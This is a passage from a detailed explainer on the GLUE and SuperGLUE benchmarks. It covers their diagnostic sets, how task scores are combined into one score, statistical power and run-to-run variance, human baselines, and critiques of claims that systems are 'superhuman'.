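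*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the best GLUE score had passed the human baseline, while the diagnostic result was only 42. Systems handled double negation considerably better than before, but restrictivity remained hard. Despite better pretraining, they still performed near or below chance on downward monotonicity and disjunction (sentences with "or"). Disjunction may be another case of the same shortcut, since "the keys are in the car or the kitchen" does not entail "the keys are in the car".

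### The two-class version in SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set because it was still difficult. MNLI is not one of SuperGLUE's tasks, however, so SuperGLUE asked teams to use their RTE model instead. RTE has only two labels, so the diagnostic set also became a two-class test, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged. Its metric is the ordinary Matthews correlation coefficient.

A SuperGLUE diagnostic score is therefore not directly comparable with a GLUE one. Scores also depend heavily on the training data. BERT scored 23 when trained with its makers' standard method on RTE alone, and 38 when trained on MNLI first.

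The human baseline changed as well. Hired workers practised on RTE examples and then labelled 100 diagnostic examples. Five workers labelled each example, and the majority vote determined its final label. These labels reached 88% accuracy and a correlation of about 77.

SuperGLUE also added Winogender, a diagnostic for gender bias. In an invented pair of examples, the first has the premise "The plumber phoned the customer because she was running late" and the hypothesis "The plumber was running late". The second only changes "she" to "he". The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which a system gives the same answer to both examples.

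A system can get a parity score of 100 by giving the same answer to everything, so the score means little without the accuracy. BERT got a parity score of 97.8 but an accuracy of only 51.7%, which is close to guessing. The SuperGLUE paper notes that even a good result on both measures would not show that a system is unbiased, because Winogender covers only one kind of bias and has no examples with gender-neutral "they".

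### First place with a score of −0.4

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, reproduce the results of the five systems then at the top of the SuperGLUE leaderboard:

| System, in order of rank | RTE accuracy | Diagnostic set | Winogender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega v2 | 96.0 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 93.5 | 72.3 | 96.1 |
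| Turing NLR v5 | 94.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 92.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1 | 72.9 | 95.5 |
| Human baseline | 93.6 | 76.6 | 99.3 |

Four of the five had come close to the human baseline on the diagnostic set. Since that baseline is based on 100 examples, a gap of four points could be due to chance. The overall scores do not show whether these systems still had trouble with downward monotonicity.

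The exception is Vega v2, which took first place in October 2022 with an average of 91.3 and had the best RTE result of the five. A model that good at RTE should do much better than chance on other entailment pairs, yet its diagnostic score was −0.4.

Judging from the scores, the most likely explanation is that the uploaded diagnostic answers were nearly all the same. Identical answers would produce a correlation of about zero and a perfect parity score. The SuperGLUE paper reports the same two numbers, −0.4 and 100, for a baseline that averages GloVe vectors, and that baseline's Winogender accuracy was exactly 50%. The scores do not show why a team would submit such answers.

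The result did not affect Vega v2's rank because SuperGLUE's average leaves out both diagnostics, so a team competing for first place had little reason to work on them. The team's report, *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), omits the diagnostics from its copies of the leaderboard.

The parity score affected a later comparison. Declerck and colleagues count machines as ahead of humans on 6 of 10 SuperGLUE tasks. One of the six is Winogender, where only Vega v2 is ahead, so the count would be five without that score.

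### Limits on its use

Wang and colleagues warn against treating the diagnostic set as a benchmark. They chose the examples by hand, and NLI has no natural mix of examples, so they do not expect results on the set to predict performance in applications. They recommend comparing models on the same category, but not comparing one model's results across categories. The categories differ in difficulty and in how often each label occurs. Contradictions make up 14% of the examples on predicate-argument structure and 32% of those on knowledge.

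Researchers have not always followed this advice. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, used the diagnostic set as one of eight benchmarks and averaged the results. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on different NLI datasets. Training on MNLI gave 81.9% accuracy on the diagnostic set, and training on 515,000 pairs written by a large language model gave 86.1%.

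The test appears to have used two labels, judging by *data diversity nli ood test*, a Hugging Face dataset that seems to contain its examples. If so, the closest human figure is SuperGLUE's 88%, and the model did about as well as the hired workers. The average does not show which phenomena improved, which the diagnostic set was meant to reveal.

A more basic objection is that experts can only write tests for phenomena they know about, so the tests may miss other ways a system fails. Wang and colleagues partly concede this, calling their categories "just one lens" and saying that the categories follow no particular linguistic theory.

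AL Jallad and colleagues compare GLUE's four categories with nine in a Chinese set and five in an Arabic one, and find that test makers don't agree on which phenomena to list or even what to call them. They propose a common standard, similar to an industrial one. This would make it easier to compare results between sets, but it would still contain only known phenomena.

One response is to keep extending the list of categories. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) sorts NLI pairs by grammatical construction, including some constructions that have no named category in GLUE, such as "let alone" and the pattern in "the more they work, the more I will pay them".

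Another approach is to have people study a model's answers and write new examples that it gets wrong. This can uncover failures nobody predicted, although Declerck and colleagues warn that the writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses of one model. Jung and colleagues' best model scored 86.1% on GLUE's diagnostic set but only 57.0% on the last of three rounds of ANLI, an NLI dataset made this way. Part of the gap may be because ANLI has three possible answers.

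## How nine task results become one score

Four of GLUE's nine tasks (MRPC, QQP, STS-B and MNLI) have two metrics each, and GLUE first averages those two. It then averages the nine task scores with equal weight:

$$\text{GLUE score} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9}\left(\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t} s_{t,m}\right)$$

Here $M_t$ is the number of metrics for task *t*, and $s_{t,m}$ is the system's result on metric *m*, multiplied by 100. For example, the best system at launch had an accuracy of 78.0 and an F1 of 84.4 on MRPC, so its MRPC score is 81.2. The table shows the calculation of its GLUE score and the scores of two versions of a simpler network that Wang and colleagues trained separately for each task.

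| Task | Best launch system | Network with GloVe | Same network with ELMo | Change from GloVe to ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 15.7 | 35.0 | +19.3 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 85.9 | 90.2 | +4.3 |
| MRPC | 81.2 | 74.35 | 74.9 | +0.55 |
| QQP | 73.7 | 71.55 | 75.65 | +4.1 |
| STS-B | 73.25 | 64.4 | 62.1 | −2.3 |
| MNLI | 74.3 | 70.55 | 73.15 | +2.6 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 75.7 | 71.7 | −4.0 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 | −2.7 |
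| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 630.25 | 576.05 | 597.9 | +21.85 |
| Sum divided by nine | 70.0 | 64.0 | 66.4 | +2.4 |

(The published score for the GloVe network is 63.9, slightly less than its task results give.)

Nearly nine tenths of the gain from ELMo comes from CoLA, but the two averages alone don't show this. With ELMo, the network got worse at STS-B, QNLI and RTE, and its average over the eight tasks other than CoLA rose only from 70.0 to 70.4.

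The WNLI row is the same for every launch system because none had beaten the constant answer "not entailment", so Wang and colleagues replaced all their WNLI predictions with it. WNLI therefore added 7.2 points to every GLUE score and did not separate the systems. It mattered much more once teams found ways to solve it. By May 2020 the best WNLI result was 94.5%, about 43 more correct answers than the constant guess gets. Those answers add 3.3 points to the GLUE score, more than MT-DNN's lead over BERT.

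### Scores on different scales

A score of 50 means coin-tossing on SST-2, but on CoLA it is far better than any launch system managed. F1 has its own peculiarities. For MRPC, precision *P* is the share of pairs the system calls equivalent that really are equivalent, and recall *R* is the share of equivalent pairs that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A program that ignores the text and always gives the more common answer would get a task score of about 74 on MRPC and about 32 on QQP. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are equivalent, so the program gets an accuracy of 68 and an F1 of 81. In QQP, 63% of the pairs are not equivalent, so it gets an accuracy of 63, but its F1 is zero because it never labels a pair as equivalent.

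The same program would score 0 on CoLA and STS-B, about 33 on MNLI, about 50 on SST-2, QNLI and RTE, and 65.1 on WNLI. Its GLUE score would be roughly 39, though the test sets may have slightly different proportions of answers. Both versions of the simpler network do about as well on MRPC as this program.

Equal weighting treats a point as the same amount of progress on every task, and every task as equally important. The tasks still differ in their influence on the ranking because some have more varied results than others. The launch systems' scores ranged from 0 to 35 on CoLA, but only from 80.0 to 90.4 on SST-2.

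### Correlations between the tasks

An average is easier to interpret if its parts measure the same thing. Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, trained 53 sentence encoders in different ways and tested each on all nine tasks. One group learned from scratch, on tasks such as translation or predicting Reddit replies. The other two started from ELMo or BERT and received extra training. The researchers calculated how well an encoder's result on one task predicted its result on another.

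| Pair | From scratch | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA and GLUE score | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| QQP and GLUE score | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.41 |
| CoLA and STS-B | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.34 |
| MNLI and SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| MNLI and RTE | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

MNLI and RTE are nearly the same task, so results on them should be closely correlated. Among the encoders trained from scratch, however, MNLI results correlated far more strongly with sentiment results than with RTE results, which at face value indicates poor convergent validity.

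However, the encoders in that group had development scores between 66.9 and 70.4, and chance can easily hide a relationship within such a narrow range. The correlation of 0.86 is also less impressive than it looks, because CoLA is part of the GLUE score and its results varied a lot. They varied because pretraining on next-word prediction helped CoLA much more than other tasks. Some of the high correlations in the BERT group arose because certain kinds of extra training made BERT worse at many tasks.

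The correlations therefore depend heavily on which systems are compared. They are still good evidence against treating the nine tasks as interchangeable measures of one ability, since a method that raises the score on one task may have no effect on another or lower its score.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, looks at individual questions. It assumes that each system has an ability θ and that each question has a difficulty β, a discrimination α (how sharply it separates weaker from stronger systems) and a guessing rate γ. The probability of a correct answer is:

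$$p = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

On a two-choice question with γ = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 0, systems with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 answer correctly with probabilities of 0.56, 0.75 and 0.94. Systems with abilities of 3 and 4 both answer correctly more than 99.8% of the time, so their answers give almost no information about which is better.

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, fitted this formula to 29 English datasets using 18 pretrained models, each at five stages of training. For every question, they measured how steep the curve was at the best model's ability level. MNLI was among the flattest datasets, meaning most of its questions could no longer separate strong models. The gap between RoBERTa and human performance on a dataset correlated only weakly (0.21) with this steepness.

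The results are limited evidence about GLUE as a whole, since MNLI and RTE were the only GLUE tasks included in their GLUE form. The formula also gives each system a single ability, so the study assumes, without testing, that one ability underlies all the datasets. High discrimination does not guarantee validity either. Questions that ask for a phrase from a passage discriminated best, but Vania and colleagues suggest that this may be because such questions have many more possible answers.

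*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) looks for a common factor directly, using results from 16 AI systems on benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It reports that one combined dimension accounts for 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation in results on individual tasks. Some of the difference is probably noise that averaging removes, but averaging can also hide real disagreement between tasks. As with the benchmark comparisons by Desai and colleagues, a strong common dimension may simply mean that some systems are better at everything. The percentages do not carry over to GLUE, whose tests are very different.

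### Small test sets

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a system's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent examples, the standard error is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a system with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error on WNLI's 146 examples is 2.5 points, and about 95% of samples of that size would give a score within 4.9 points of the true value. On a test of 1,700 examples, about the size of MRPC's, the standard error is 0.7 points and the 95% range is 1.4 points either way. On QQP, with 391,000 examples, the range is less than 0.1 points either way.

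Because GLUE weights its tasks equally, WNLI's large error adds to the error in the overall score. If a system had 90% accuracy on all seven tasks that use accuracy, WNLI would contribute about twice as much sampling error as the other six combined.

Comparing two systems on the same test is more precise, because examples that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Suppose two systems disagree on 12 WNLI examples, and the first is right on 8 of them and the second on 4. The first leads by 2.7 points. McNemar's test, the standard one for this situation, divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum:

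$$\chi^2 = \frac{(8-4)^2}{8+4} = 1.33$$

This is well below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With 1,700 examples and the same proportions, the counts would be 93 and 47 and the result would be 15.1, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually want at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing system that each GLUE task could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result.

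| Task | Smallest detectable improvement (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues predicted what such tests would have shown. They estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. They based these estimates on past trends because they did not have most of the systems' answers. But power on the three smallest test sets was low enough that moderate errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion.

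Low statistical power also makes published gains look too large. When a test can reliably detect only big differences, a small improvement usually reaches significance only if chance has exaggerated it.

Card and colleagues did not study the statistical power of the nine-task average. A system with small real gains on many tasks might have a convincing overall lead even if none of those gains was convincing on its own.

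As systems get better, it takes larger test sets to detect further improvements. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes a twentieth of the errors, as does going from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand examples are enough to detect the first improvement, but the second needs about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

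### Differences between training runs

The GLUE score also varies by chance between training runs. Devlin and colleagues saw this kind of variation when fine-tuning BERT on small datasets. Wang, Hula and colleagues repeated three of their experiments five times each. The standard deviation of the GLUE score was 0.2 for ELMo with extra training on MNLI, 0.4 for an encoder with no pretraining and 0.5 for BERT.

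With a standard deviation of 0.5, two runs of the same BERT system would differ by a point or more about one time in six. Five repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but a one-point lead based on one run of each system is weak evidence that the leading system is better.

GLUE's creators ran each launch system three times and, like Devlin and colleagues, kept the best run. If BERT's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best of three runs will average 0.4 points above a typical run on the development set, and the best of thirty will average a point above it. The advantage on the test set should be smaller, because some of the best run's lead is luck with the development examples. Still, a team that has the resources for more runs can score higher without a better method.

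### Geometric and harmonic means

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argue that the ordinary average is the wrong way to combine such different results. They recalculated the leaderboards with two other means:

$$\text{Geometric} = \sqrt[n]{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n} \qquad \text{Harmonic} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{x_n}}$$

The geometric and harmonic means both penalise uneven results. A system that scores 90 on one task and 50 on another has an ordinary average of 70, a geometric mean of 67.1 and a harmonic mean of 64.3. A system that scores 70 on both tasks gets 70 by all three measures.

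Using the geometric mean doesn't solve the problem with CoLA, because it responds to proportional changes, and replacing GloVe with ELMo more than doubled the CoLA score. The network's geometric mean rises by 5.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary average, and CoLA accounts for 99% of the proportional gain. The launch system that averages GloVe vectors scored 0 on CoLA, so its geometric mean would be 0 regardless of its scores on the other tasks.

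Shavrina and Malykh's best-known finding is that people return to first place on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. On SuperGLUE, the human baseline has a geometric mean of 88.7, and DeBERTa, the top model at the time, has 87.6. The reversal on SuperGLUE comes from including the two diagnostics, which the benchmark's own average leaves out, and not from changing the type of mean. On the eight main tasks alone, DeBERTa's geometric mean is still higher, at 89.9 against 89.1. With the diagnostics included, people lead even on the ordinary average, by 89.4 to 88.3.

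### Voting methods

Another option is to treat the tasks as voters and the systems as candidates. Each task ranks the systems, so it no longer matters that one task uses accuracy and another a correlation. Rofin and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, propose several voting rules, which can also handle missing results. *Metritocracy* (2025) mentions a separate proposal to use the Borda count, in which a system gets a point for every rival it beats on each task.

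In a Borda count, a weaker third system can decide which of two leading systems comes first, even when the leaders' own results stay the same. GLUE's launch results show this weakness. GenSen averaged 66.2, and the separately trained network with ELMo and attention averaged 66.5. Each beat the other on four tasks, and they tied on WNLI. If the plain GloVe network is added to the comparison, the ELMo network beats GenSen by 10 Borda points to 9. If the system that averages GloVe vectors is added instead, GenSen wins by 12 to 9.

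Other rules for combining rankings have this problem too. Arrow's theorem, a result from the theory of elections, shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can always follow the voters when they all agree, rank any two candidates without regard to the others, and avoid giving one voter all the power. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to benchmarks that combine rankings.

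Ranks also don't show the size of a lead. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 language models used as judges of other models' answers. It reports that 11 of them moved by four or more places depending on which of three benchmarks was used. It also reports that when scores are close, small differences can produce large changes in rank.

Voting changes what a team can gain by training on a benchmark's own data, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats as manipulation of the vote. Every extra point on a task raises an average, but under a voting rule an improvement helps only when the system catches up with or overtakes a rival on that task.

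### The choice of tasks

Averaging avoids the problem of irrelevant candidates, since adding a third system does not change the averages of the first two. But averages are sensitive to the choice of metric. If GLUE scored CoLA by accuracy, systems' scores on that task would probably differ less, and CoLA would have less influence on the ranking.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much model rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks, which they call diversity, and how much the overall ranking shifts under irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models or rescaling a metric. Their research group, Social Foundations of Computation, reports that across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive to such changes. This makes sense because a small change is unlikely to alter the overall ranking when every task ranks the models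 the same way, though such a benchmark hardly needs more than one task. GLUE's makers wanted varied tasks, but this finding suggests that variety also tends to make the overall ranking less stable.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the ranking of about 55 models for every possible selection from SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. The top three models, in order, differed in almost 60 of the 70 selections.

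Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so their scores may have been close and their order easy to change. The number of winners also doesn't show how often each one won. The study gives more reason to doubt the exact order of similar models than to doubt a large gap, such as BERT's lead over the best system at launch.

Dehghani and colleagues also object that averaging favours all-round systems over specialists, because a poor result on any task can ruin a system's chances. This seems overstated, since a strong result can offset weak ones in an ordinary average, as the ELMo network's CoLA result did. The objection applies better to the geometric and harmonic means, which a single low score reduces more.

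### Why GLUE's makers kept the average

In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they were "lacking a fair criterion" for anything else. This is reasonable, since weighting by test size would give QQP more than 90% of the total, and weighting by importance would require agreement on which parts of language understanding matter most. Equal weights are also easy to check, and fixing them in advance prevents teams from choosing weights that favour their own system.

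The reasons for using a single score are partly practical. Wang and colleagues wanted a simple measure of progress that would be hard to game. Bowman and Dahl argue that the lack of a trustworthy metric discourages newcomers and non-specialists from contributing and lets specialists pick whichever evaluation makes their work look good. A single score is easier for an outsider to follow than nine, but its simplicity does not guarantee that it is trustworthy, as Bowman and Dahl's argument requires.

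Some benchmarks have no overall score. Shavrina and Malykh note that KILT, a collection of tasks that require factual knowledge, reports only the individual results.

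## Comparison with human performance and the move to SuperGLUE

A GLUE score of 80 is hard to judge without knowing what a competent reader would get. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured this and arrived at 87.1, which became GLUE's human baseline. (ELMo and BERT share their names with Muppets.)

### How people scored 87.1

Nangia and Bowman hired online crowdworkers. For each task, a worker read brief instructions and answered 20 examples from the development set, with a button that revealed the correct answers. Workers who got at least 65% right could continue, but this filter was weak because they could change an answer after seeing the correct one.

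The workers then labelled 500 randomly chosen test examples per task, or 145 for WNLI, with five workers labelling each one. The researchers took the majority answer, or the average for STS-B, where the answer is a rating. The human baseline is therefore the score of a small panel, which usually does better than a typical member would alone.

The table compares the panel with BERT and with the leading system on 24 May 2019, a later version of MT-DNN. For tasks with two metrics, the figure is their average.

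| Task | People | BERT | Leader in May 2019 | People's lead over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 2.9 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 87.35 | 89.65 | −3.8 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 80.7 | 81.15 | −10.75 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 87.05 | 89.25 | 5.6 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.65 | 6.1 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | −1.5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 23.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 30.8 |
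| GLUE score | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 6.6 |

More than 90% of the human lead over BERT comes from RTE and WNLI, the two tasks with the least training data. On the other seven tasks, people led by an average of only 0.6 points. People outscored the top GLUE system in May 2019 only because of WNLI. Without that task, the system averaged 86.2 and people averaged 85.9, although the system was scored on a newer release of QNLI than people were.

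Some developers had dismissed WNLI as broken. Humans scored 95.9 on it, which shows that its test questions have clear answers, but the split between its training and development examples is still flawed.

### Why BERT won on Quora questions

On QQP, BERT's F1 was 72.1 and the panel's was 59.5. Whether two questions mean the same thing can depend on how strict the reader is, as with the invented pair "How can I learn to swim?" and "What is the fastest way to learn to swim?" A worker has to guess how strict Quora's labellers were. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the labels, and they had no access to the guidelines behind the dataset. Their workers saw 20 examples, while BERT trained on 364,000, enough to learn roughly how strict the labellers were.

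Human scores also depend on the annotators' expertise. On CoLA, an earlier study with five linguistics PhD students produced a human score of 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman therefore call their baseline a conservative estimate.

To test whether unclear instructions were lowering human scores, they looked only at examples on which all five workers agreed. Vague instructions should lower people's scores but not BERT's, whereas difficult examples should lower both. On these examples, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. BERT's F1 lead on QQP shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9, and people overtook BERT on MRPC.

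These results support the explanation, but the selection also favours people, because five workers are most likely to agree on examples that people find easy. Choosing the examples on which five copies of BERT agree would presumably help BERT similarly.

Nangia and Bowman also fine-tuned BERT on less data. It scored 75.8 with at most 5,000 examples per task, 70.7 with 1,000, and 68.5 with 500. On MNLI's matched test set, BERT scored 61.8% with 500 examples, while people scored 92.0% after 20 examples. BERT also fell behind people on QQP and MRPC. It lost comparatively little on QNLI, where it still scored 85.7% with 500 examples, perhaps because both QNLI and much of BERT's pretraining text come from Wikipedia.

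BERT was therefore far behind the human workers by Bowman's standard, which is that a network should already understand English when it starts a task. The comparison is still uneven, because the workers had written instructions and BERT had to learn each task from labelled examples alone.

### Passing the human baseline

The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 80.5 with BERT, then to 83.9 on 24 May 2019 and 88.4 by early July 2019. Wang and colleagues credit the 88.4 to XLNet, another pretrained model, though sources differ on which system first passed the estimated human score of 87.1.

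Much of the late rise probably came from WNLI. For more than a year, no system beat the constant answer. Then several teams generated extra training examples with simple rules and raised the best accuracy to 90.4%. An improvement from 65.1% to 90.4% adds 2.8 points to the GLUE score, which had risen 4.5 points in total since 24 May.

The July leader beat the human baseline on four of the nine tasks. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, although they saw plenty of room for improvement towards its broader goals. GLUE had reached saturation, meaning that the best systems scored so high that the benchmark no longer separated them.

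### Choosing tasks that BERT found hard

For SuperGLUE, released in May 2019, the team invited other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. A task had to test understanding of English text, be solvable by most college-educated English speakers, and be too hard for the best existing systems. It also needed public training data, a suitable licence, a fairly simple format and an automatic metric that agrees with human judgement.

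The team then tested both BERT and crowdworkers on the remaining candidates. It dropped tasks that people found too hard without long training and tasks on which BERT was already too close to them. These are some of the rejected candidates:

| Rejected task | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases among sentences with scrambled words (PAWS-Wiki) | 91.9 | 84 |
| Spotting insincere questions on Quora | 67.2 | 66.7 |
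| Finding whom a pronoun refers to (GAP) | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Judging whether a search query is a well-formed question | 82.3 | 88.4 |

Selecting tasks this way makes sense for a benchmark meant to last, but it means that the initial gap between human and machine scores on SuperGLUE isn't a general estimate of how far machines were behind people. A different selection from the same proposals would have given a smaller gap, or none.

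Eight tasks remained after the selection for SuperGLUE. In the table below, BERT++ is BERT with additional training on a related dataset, such as MNLI, before fine-tuning on four of the tasks.

| Task | What the system does | Training examples | BERT++ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (Boolean Questions) | Answers a yes/no question about a passage | 9,427 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB (CommitmentBank) | Judges whether a writer is committed to a claim | 250 | 87.55 | 97.35 |
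| COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) | Picks the likelier cause or effect of an event | 400 | 73.8 | 100 |
| MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension) | Marks each proposed answer to a question true or false | 5,100 | 47.05 | 66.85 |
| ReCoRD (Reading Comprehension with Commonsense Reasoning) | Fills in a missing name in a sentence about a news article | 101,000 | 71.65 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Judges entailment, as in GLUE | 2,500 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
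| WiC (Word-in-Context) | Decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 6,000 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC (Winograd Schema Challenge) | Decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | 64.3 | 100 |
| SuperGLUE score | | | 71.5 | 89.8 |

In one COPA example, the system is given the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Scores on MultiRC are low partly because half of the task score depends on judging every proposed answer to a question correctly.

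SuperGLUE includes versions of GLUE's two hardest tasks, RTE and WNLI, the latter as WSC. WSC uses the same kind of material as WNLI, but its training, development and test sets share no sentences, which removes the quirk in WNLI's data.

SuperGLUE also fixed some problems with GLUE's rules. Systems may not share information between test examples, which rules out the ranking method that had made QNLI easier. Teams may still submit twice a day, but only six times a month.

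### How quickly the new gap closed

BERT++ trailed people by about 18 points, and Wang and colleagues expected the gaps on individual tasks to be hard to close. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a 2019 score of 89.3 for Google's T5 model, half a point below the human baseline. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) ranks Microsoft's DeBERTa first with 90.3, but notes that a model can exceed the human average without outperforming people on every task.

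In a 2022 retrospective, Wang writes that the best models had matched crowdworkers within six months of SuperGLUE's release, even though its tasks had been carefully selected to be difficult. Wang thought another benchmark built the same way was unlikely to stay difficult for long. Bowman had reached a similar view in 2020, asking whether researchers were getting better at building models faster than at building hard tests.

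Later benchmarks tried other approaches. BIG-bench, which Wang calls the most obvious successor, had 209 tasks by 2022, including crosswords and cryobiology questions in Spanish. Dynabench, like ANLI, uses examples that people write to make current models fail.

Teams have since stopped competing for first place on SuperGLUE. CodeSOTA dates the end of the competition to 2022, with Vega v2 in first place, 0.1 points ahead of ST-MoE-32B. In June 2026, Wizwand's *Natural Language Understanding*, a page that collects published results, still listed Vega v2's 91.3 as the best SuperGLUE score. Because that score dates from the end of the competition, it should not be taken as the limit of current models. On GLUE, the human baseline had dropped to 23rd place by 2023. Researchers still use the GLUE tasks, but mostly to compare methods of training or compressing models.

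### Objections to "superhuman" scores

By 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE, and some researchers described the leading systems as superhuman. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparison does not support that claim. They point out that Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, whereas human baselines for language tasks often come from hired workers with a little practice.

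In most cases, people also answered fewer test questions than the models did. On BoolQ, for example, models answered all 3,245 questions, while people answered 100. People labelled the full test set for only three of SuperGLUE's ten datasets (eight tasks and two diagnostics).

A random sample should not favour either side on average, but it makes the human score imprecise. People answered 89% of 100 BoolQ questions correctly, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4, so its lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance. BoolQ alone adds about 0.4 points of standard error to the human average, nearly as much as DeBERTa's overall lead of 0.5. The perfect human score on COPA is also uncertain, because it too comes from 100 examples, and someone who is right 97% of the time would get all 100 right about once in twenty attempts.

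The method of calculating the human score also varied by task. Most tasks used a majority vote, but WiC's 80% is an average of individual scores. A majority vote would probably have raised it, and people already scored higher than the leading systems on that task.

Annotators' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's creators had relabelled, and MultiRC's pay is unknown. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may have led to careless work. This is plausible, since machines outscored humans by wide margins on ReCoRD and MultiRC, but the effect of pay is hard to isolate because the tasks differ in many other ways.

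Some of the official answers are simply wrong:

- A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true".
- A MultiRC question about motion counts "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect.
- Another MultiRC passage says that an art collector died at 81. "At the age of 81" counts as true and "81" as false, while "80 years old" counts as true.

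Such mistakes would lower everyone's score by about the same amount if they were random. But when the training and test sets contain the same kind of mistake, a fine-tuned model can learn to reproduce it, which a careful reader has no reason to do.

Some of the alleged errors are debatable, however. In a CB example, someone says "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" The hypothesis is that they have made one, and the official answer is "false". Tedeschi and colleagues say it should be neutral, since the speaker does not know. But CB labels are meant to reflect what the speaker appears to believe, and by that standard "false" is a reasonable answer. Even experts can lose points by following a different convention from the labellers.

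Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that their criticism does not show that people are better than machines either. Showing this would require a new comparison under fair conditions, which they leave to others.

Recent guidelines for human baselines include some of what GLUE's baseline lacked. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples and tools as the AI system, and testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part and how the human test differed from the model's.

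### Predicting the majority answer

A model can also outscore people when the data contains no mistakes. In the 2020 talk, Bowman asks whether "I ate a burrito" entails "I ate a sandwich". People disagree about such examples, and the official answer is often the one most annotators chose. Bowman thinks models are probably better than people at predicting that choice.

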